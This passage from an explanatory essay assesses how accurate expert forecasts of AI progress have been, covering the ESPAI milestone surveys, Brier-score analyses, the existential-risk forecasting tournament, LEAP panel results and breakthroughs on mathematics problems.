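where p is the probability given for an event by the day of the check, and o is 1 if the event has happened and 0 if it hasn't. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The choice of events can easily bias a check of the surveys' accuracy. If the check covers only milestones that AI has reached, it will include some that came decades early but none that will come decades late, because those haven't happened yet. It will also be biased if it covers only forecasts whose median dates have passed, because it will leave out every milestone that AI reached before a median date still in the future. A fair check scores every forecast on the survey's list as of one fixed date.

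### Predictions before the large surveys

Michie's 1972 poll is hard to score. The respondents who expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years were wrong. Those who chose fifty years were predicting it for 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and whether they were wrong depends on what "adult human level" means. Those who chose more than fifty years may still be right.

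Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked predictions more broadly in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They started from a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the statement, regardless of the decade. Such a date is near enough to interest readers but far enough away that few will remember to check it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive in time for their own old age, and found no sign of it.

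The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' dates were much like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a date, for example by appealing to expert authority, and they accepted the correction.

The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. The last two ESPAI horizons, 24 and 18 years, fall in the same range, which is some reason for suspicion. But ESPAI's respondents gave 45 years in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so the field hasn't simply been repeating "about twenty years".

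### How the 2016 milestones turned out

In 2016 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The table follows nine of them, with the 2016 dates from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the later figures mainly from Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues show most of the later dates on charts, so several entries for 2023 are ranges. The fourth column shows how much the years remaining fell, on average, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It covers only people who named years and excludes the most extreme answers. Fourteen months passed between the rounds, so a fall of about 1.2 years means the expected date stayed the same.

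| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2023 | Fall in years remaining, 2022 to 2023 | When AI did it | Error in the 2016 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | mid-2019 | 2025–2033 | 0.2 | not by February 2023 | at least 3.5 years too early |
| Win the World Series of Poker | early 2020 | 2025–2033 | 1.0 | July 2019 | half a year too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | early 2022 | 2025–2033 | 0.7 | not by February 2023 | at least 1 year too early |
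| Beat the best StarCraft II players | mid-2022 | 2025–2033 | −0.5 | not by February 2023 | at least half a year too early |
| Write simple Python code | mid-2024 | 2025 (2027 in the 2022 round) | 2.5 | August 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | early 2026 | 2025–2033 | 1.2 | March 2023 | almost 3 years too late |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | late 2027 | 2025–2033 | 2.6 | unsettled | – |
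| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025–2033 | 2.9 | November 2025 | 24 years too late |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2040s | −0.1 | 2026, in part | about 33 years too late |

AI achieved five of the nine tasks earlier than the 2016 survey predicted and missed the predicted date on three. Those three involve games or a robot. The tasks AI achieved furthest ahead of the prediction are in mathematics.

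Several of the dates involve judgment. The poker entry refers to Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker but never entered the World Series. The Python entry refers to OpenAI's Codex, which wrote short programs from a description. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90. AI-generated songs have topped a specialized Billboard sales chart, but that isn't the Top 40.

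The theorem milestone requires AI to come up with theorems and prove them, and AI has clearly managed only the proving. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the year's main results, from the disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős to more than 700 solutions that OpenAI released in October. These are proofs of the required kind, but people had posed the problems.

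The forecasts are also hard to check because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab tries. DeepMind's AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players in 2019, but DeepMind then moved on to other projects. Nobody knows whether another year's work would have been enough to complete the survey's task, so some forecasts that look too early may have been right about feasibility. Tasks that AI has done may have been feasible up to a year before they were demonstrated, so the forecasts for them may have been slightly later than they look.

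### A score for all 32 tasks

The full list of 32 tasks is a fairer test than the nine in the table, which include the most striking cases. Levermore (2023), at the research organization Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 and compared the results with the chances the typical respondent had given. Levermore used only the answers of people who named years, so the dates in that analysis differ slightly from the table's.

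The answers implied that AI would have done about nine of the 32 tasks, and Levermore counted ten. Respondents had given eight tasks at least an even chance by then, and AI had done four of them. They had given the other 24 less than an even chance, and AI had done six of those. The forecasts were therefore too early for four tasks and too late for six, which is quite balanced.

The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have worsened to about 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Levermore concludes that the experts were fairly accurate and that no general shift in their dates would have helped much.

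This is a little generous. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which is nine out of 32, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Shuffling the forecasts randomly among the tasks gives an average score of about 0.27, which suggests that the experts had some idea which tasks would come first. Levermore reported 0.31, but from a single shuffle. The experts were good at estimating how many tasks AI would manage and only somewhat good at estimating which ones. Levermore's method makes them look worse than they were, because it rounds most probabilities down to 10% or 50%.

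The count of ten is also uncertain, and Levermore's own 90% range is 7 to 15. The school essay milestone, for example, was hard to judge. In the comments on the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, readers cited a philosophy professor who had found that ChatGPT wrote the best paper in the class. Levermore replied that the student might have written part of it, and asked a history teacher to mark an essay by ChatGPT. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a pass but not a high grade. Levermore still counted the milestone as unmet, but thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably met it.

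Alexander jokes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom Grace asked. That is roughly fair for the 2016 forecasts, judged as of early 2023.

The later rounds are harder to defend. The earliest date for any task in the 2023 results was 2025, for simple Python code, so respondents put poker at 2025 or later, although a program had beaten the professionals in 2019. The expected date for the school essay hadn't moved since 2022, although respondents had had almost a year to try ChatGPT. Each person answered about four tasks chosen at random, so many were probably judging areas they didn't follow, and some may have set a higher bar than the wording does. But they were wrong about what AI could already do, which should be much easier to judge than what it will do in twenty years.

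### The existential-risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy. They were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

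Four of them concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

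| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How bad this is depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, the experts' numbers would give a chance of

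0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.2%

that all four would happen, or one in 500. For the superforecasters it would be about one in 32,000. But the results are not independent, since better language models raise all four scores. If a single surprise explains everything, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. An 8.6% event is unlucky but not astonishing.

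*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters had already badly underestimated progress on such benchmarks a year earlier, when the true results fell far out in the tail of their predictions. The post's author had made the same mistake.

The experts' lead in AI may come from optimism about the technology they work on rather than superior knowledge. Optimism makes forecasts more accurate when progress is fast, but climate technology progressed more slowly than both groups expected, and there the experts were usually further off than the superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and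 the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

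### LEAP's early results and Todd's comparison

LEAP's panel has answered similar questions since 2025, and some outcomes are already known. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months. Todd founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, so the comparison includes Todd's own forecasts.

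| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
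| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row uses METR's measure of task length and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, which also asked about AGI. The best AI result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within eighteen days, the best result had risen by more than four fifths of the increase the median expert expected by December.

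The median expert's answer of 3.4 hours implies that the task length would double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed that April, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. The final error won't be known until the question closes on 31 December, but the median answer was clearly low.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen months. The LEAP survey doesn't quite fit this order, because its superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028 and its experts by 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier underestimates.

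Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd guessed that the rate would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%.

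Not every forecast in the comparison was too low. Todd expected $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Revenue figures also depend on accounting. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion below earlier reports, which had counted sales through partners in full. The misses were about AI's capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

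### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2023 ESPAI date for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input was 2050. Todd reports that by December 2024 this date had moved later, to about 2054, while the HLMI date had moved five years earlier.

In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The community around Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided Claude's approach, so the proof doesn't clearly meet ESPAI's condition about human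 input.

For a respondent who thought the chance was the same every year, a median date of 2054 implies a chance of only

1 − 2^(−1.75/29) ≈ 4%

that AI would solve such a problem by September 2026.

On LEAP's 2025 question about a Millennium Prize problem, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The event came about fourteen years before the deadline, so the first group will score well and the second badly, but hardly anyone expected it so soon. Assuming a constant yearly chance, 81% by 2040 implies about 13% by November 2026, and 30% implies about 3%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave it 7% by the end of 2027.

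Todd attributes the miss partly to the belief that original research is very different from hard exercises with known answers, so AI would do well on the exercises and then get stuck. The difference turned out to be small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. He made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

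### From late milestones to a late HLMI date

It is tempting to conclude that the HLMI date of 2042 must also be too late. The argument needs five premises:

1. Researchers' dates for milestones have mostly been too late.
2. The milestones are a fair sample of the tasks that HLMI requires.
3. The errors have several separate causes, so they reveal a general tendency.
4. The HLMI date contains the same kind of error as the milestone dates.
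5. Researchers had not already corrected the error when they gave 2042.

The record since 2023 supports the claim that the surveys' forecast dates have been too late, at least for language, programming and mathematics. The record up to February 2023 does not support it, and there is little evidence either way for physical tasks.

The milestones are probably not a fair sample of the tasks that HLMI covers. Organizers choose tasks with clear scores, and AI companies can train models much more easily on such tasks because they can reward every correct answer. Progress on these tasks is therefore probably faster than progress on work such as calming a frightened patient or managing a building site. HLMI requires machines to do all of this work, so its date depends on the last task they master. If three tasks will take 5, 10 and 30 years, halving the time for the first two still leaves 30 years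 until machines can do all three.

This objection is weaker if the respondents are right about which tasks are hard. In 2023 they put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away. Two were in mathematics, two were carrying out or replicating machine-learning research, one was working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and only one, wiring a new house, was physical. AI has therefore done much of what they thought would take longest. But they may be underestimating how long the remaining physical work will take, as they did in 2016 when they expected robots to fold laundry by early 2022.

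The errors also look less like separate pieces of evidence than their number suggests. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis are all mathematics, and the same methods of training models to reason drove progress on each. As with the tournament's four benchmarks, a single underestimate could explain most of the list. (The same problem arises among respondents, whose errors tend to go in the same direction.)

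Researchers also don't seem to build their HLMI date from their milestone dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the average milestone date moved one year earlier, while the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier. So we can't use the error in the milestone dates to correct the HLMI date. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views about risks by 2100.

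The last premise is the easiest to accept, because researchers gave the date of 2042 before nearly all the results that surprised forecasters in 2025 and 2026.

The argument supports an earlier date for AI that can do most intellectual work, but it is much weaker evidence about HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Grace and colleagues asked about a separate argument that could connect the two, which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. If it is, faster progress in programming and mathematics would also bring forward the robots that can wire houses, so an error in forecasting the first would carry over to forecasts of the second.

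### When expert judgment deserves trust

Psychologists have found that experts' reliability depends more on the task than on the person. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau compared professions with good records, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, to those with poor records, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. Experts did well when they judged things rather than human behavior, when similar problems came up repeatedly, when they could break a problem into parts, and when they found out whether they had been right.

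Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced nurse can sense an infection in a premature baby before the test results arrive because the nurse has seen many such babies and learned within days which ones were ill.

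AI timelines almost completely fail the feedback condition. HLMI will arrive at most once, so nobody can practice forecasting it. Ten-year forecasts about single tasks also give slow feedback. The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so most had never been able to check a ten-year forecast of their own. Researchers get fast feedback on whether an experiment works, but that trains a different skill from forecasting.

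The case is better on regularity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* acknowledges that political experts have done worse than crude extrapolation, but points out that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably steady over long periods. If AI is similar, there are real trends for experts to learn. That would also be a reason to extend the trends directly, as the simple formula did in the tournament, without asking experts. However, no existing measure covers everything that HLMI requires, so someone would still have to judge what level of a benchmark corresponds to HLMI.

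LEAP partly remedies the lack of feedback. Its panelists answer many questions that settle within a year or two, so they can learn from their errors, and readers can see who has been accurate. No one has yet shown that people who become good at one-year questions are also better at twenty-year ones.

Grace replies to skeptics that policy depends on guesses about AI in any case. A government that sets no rules because it expects human-level AI to be far off relies on a timeline as much as one that hurries to set them, and a guess by thousands of researchers may be better than one that nobody has examined. Grace and colleagues recommend combining the researchers' answers with trends, economic models and the views of professional forecasters.

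How much policymakers should rely on these surveys depends on what they would otherwise use. A survey is probably better than a minister's hunch, but the recent record gives little reason to prefer a survey of AI researchers, especially one that is two years old, to a careful extrapolation or the median forecast of a mixed panel.

Grace also argues that surveys correct false beliefs about what researchers think, and the poor record on mathematics does not weaken this argument. For example, the 2023 survey refutes the claim that only a few eccentrics in the field take human extinction seriously, because more than half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes that bad. That claim is about researchers' opinions, so it would still be false even if every date they gave turned out to be wrong.
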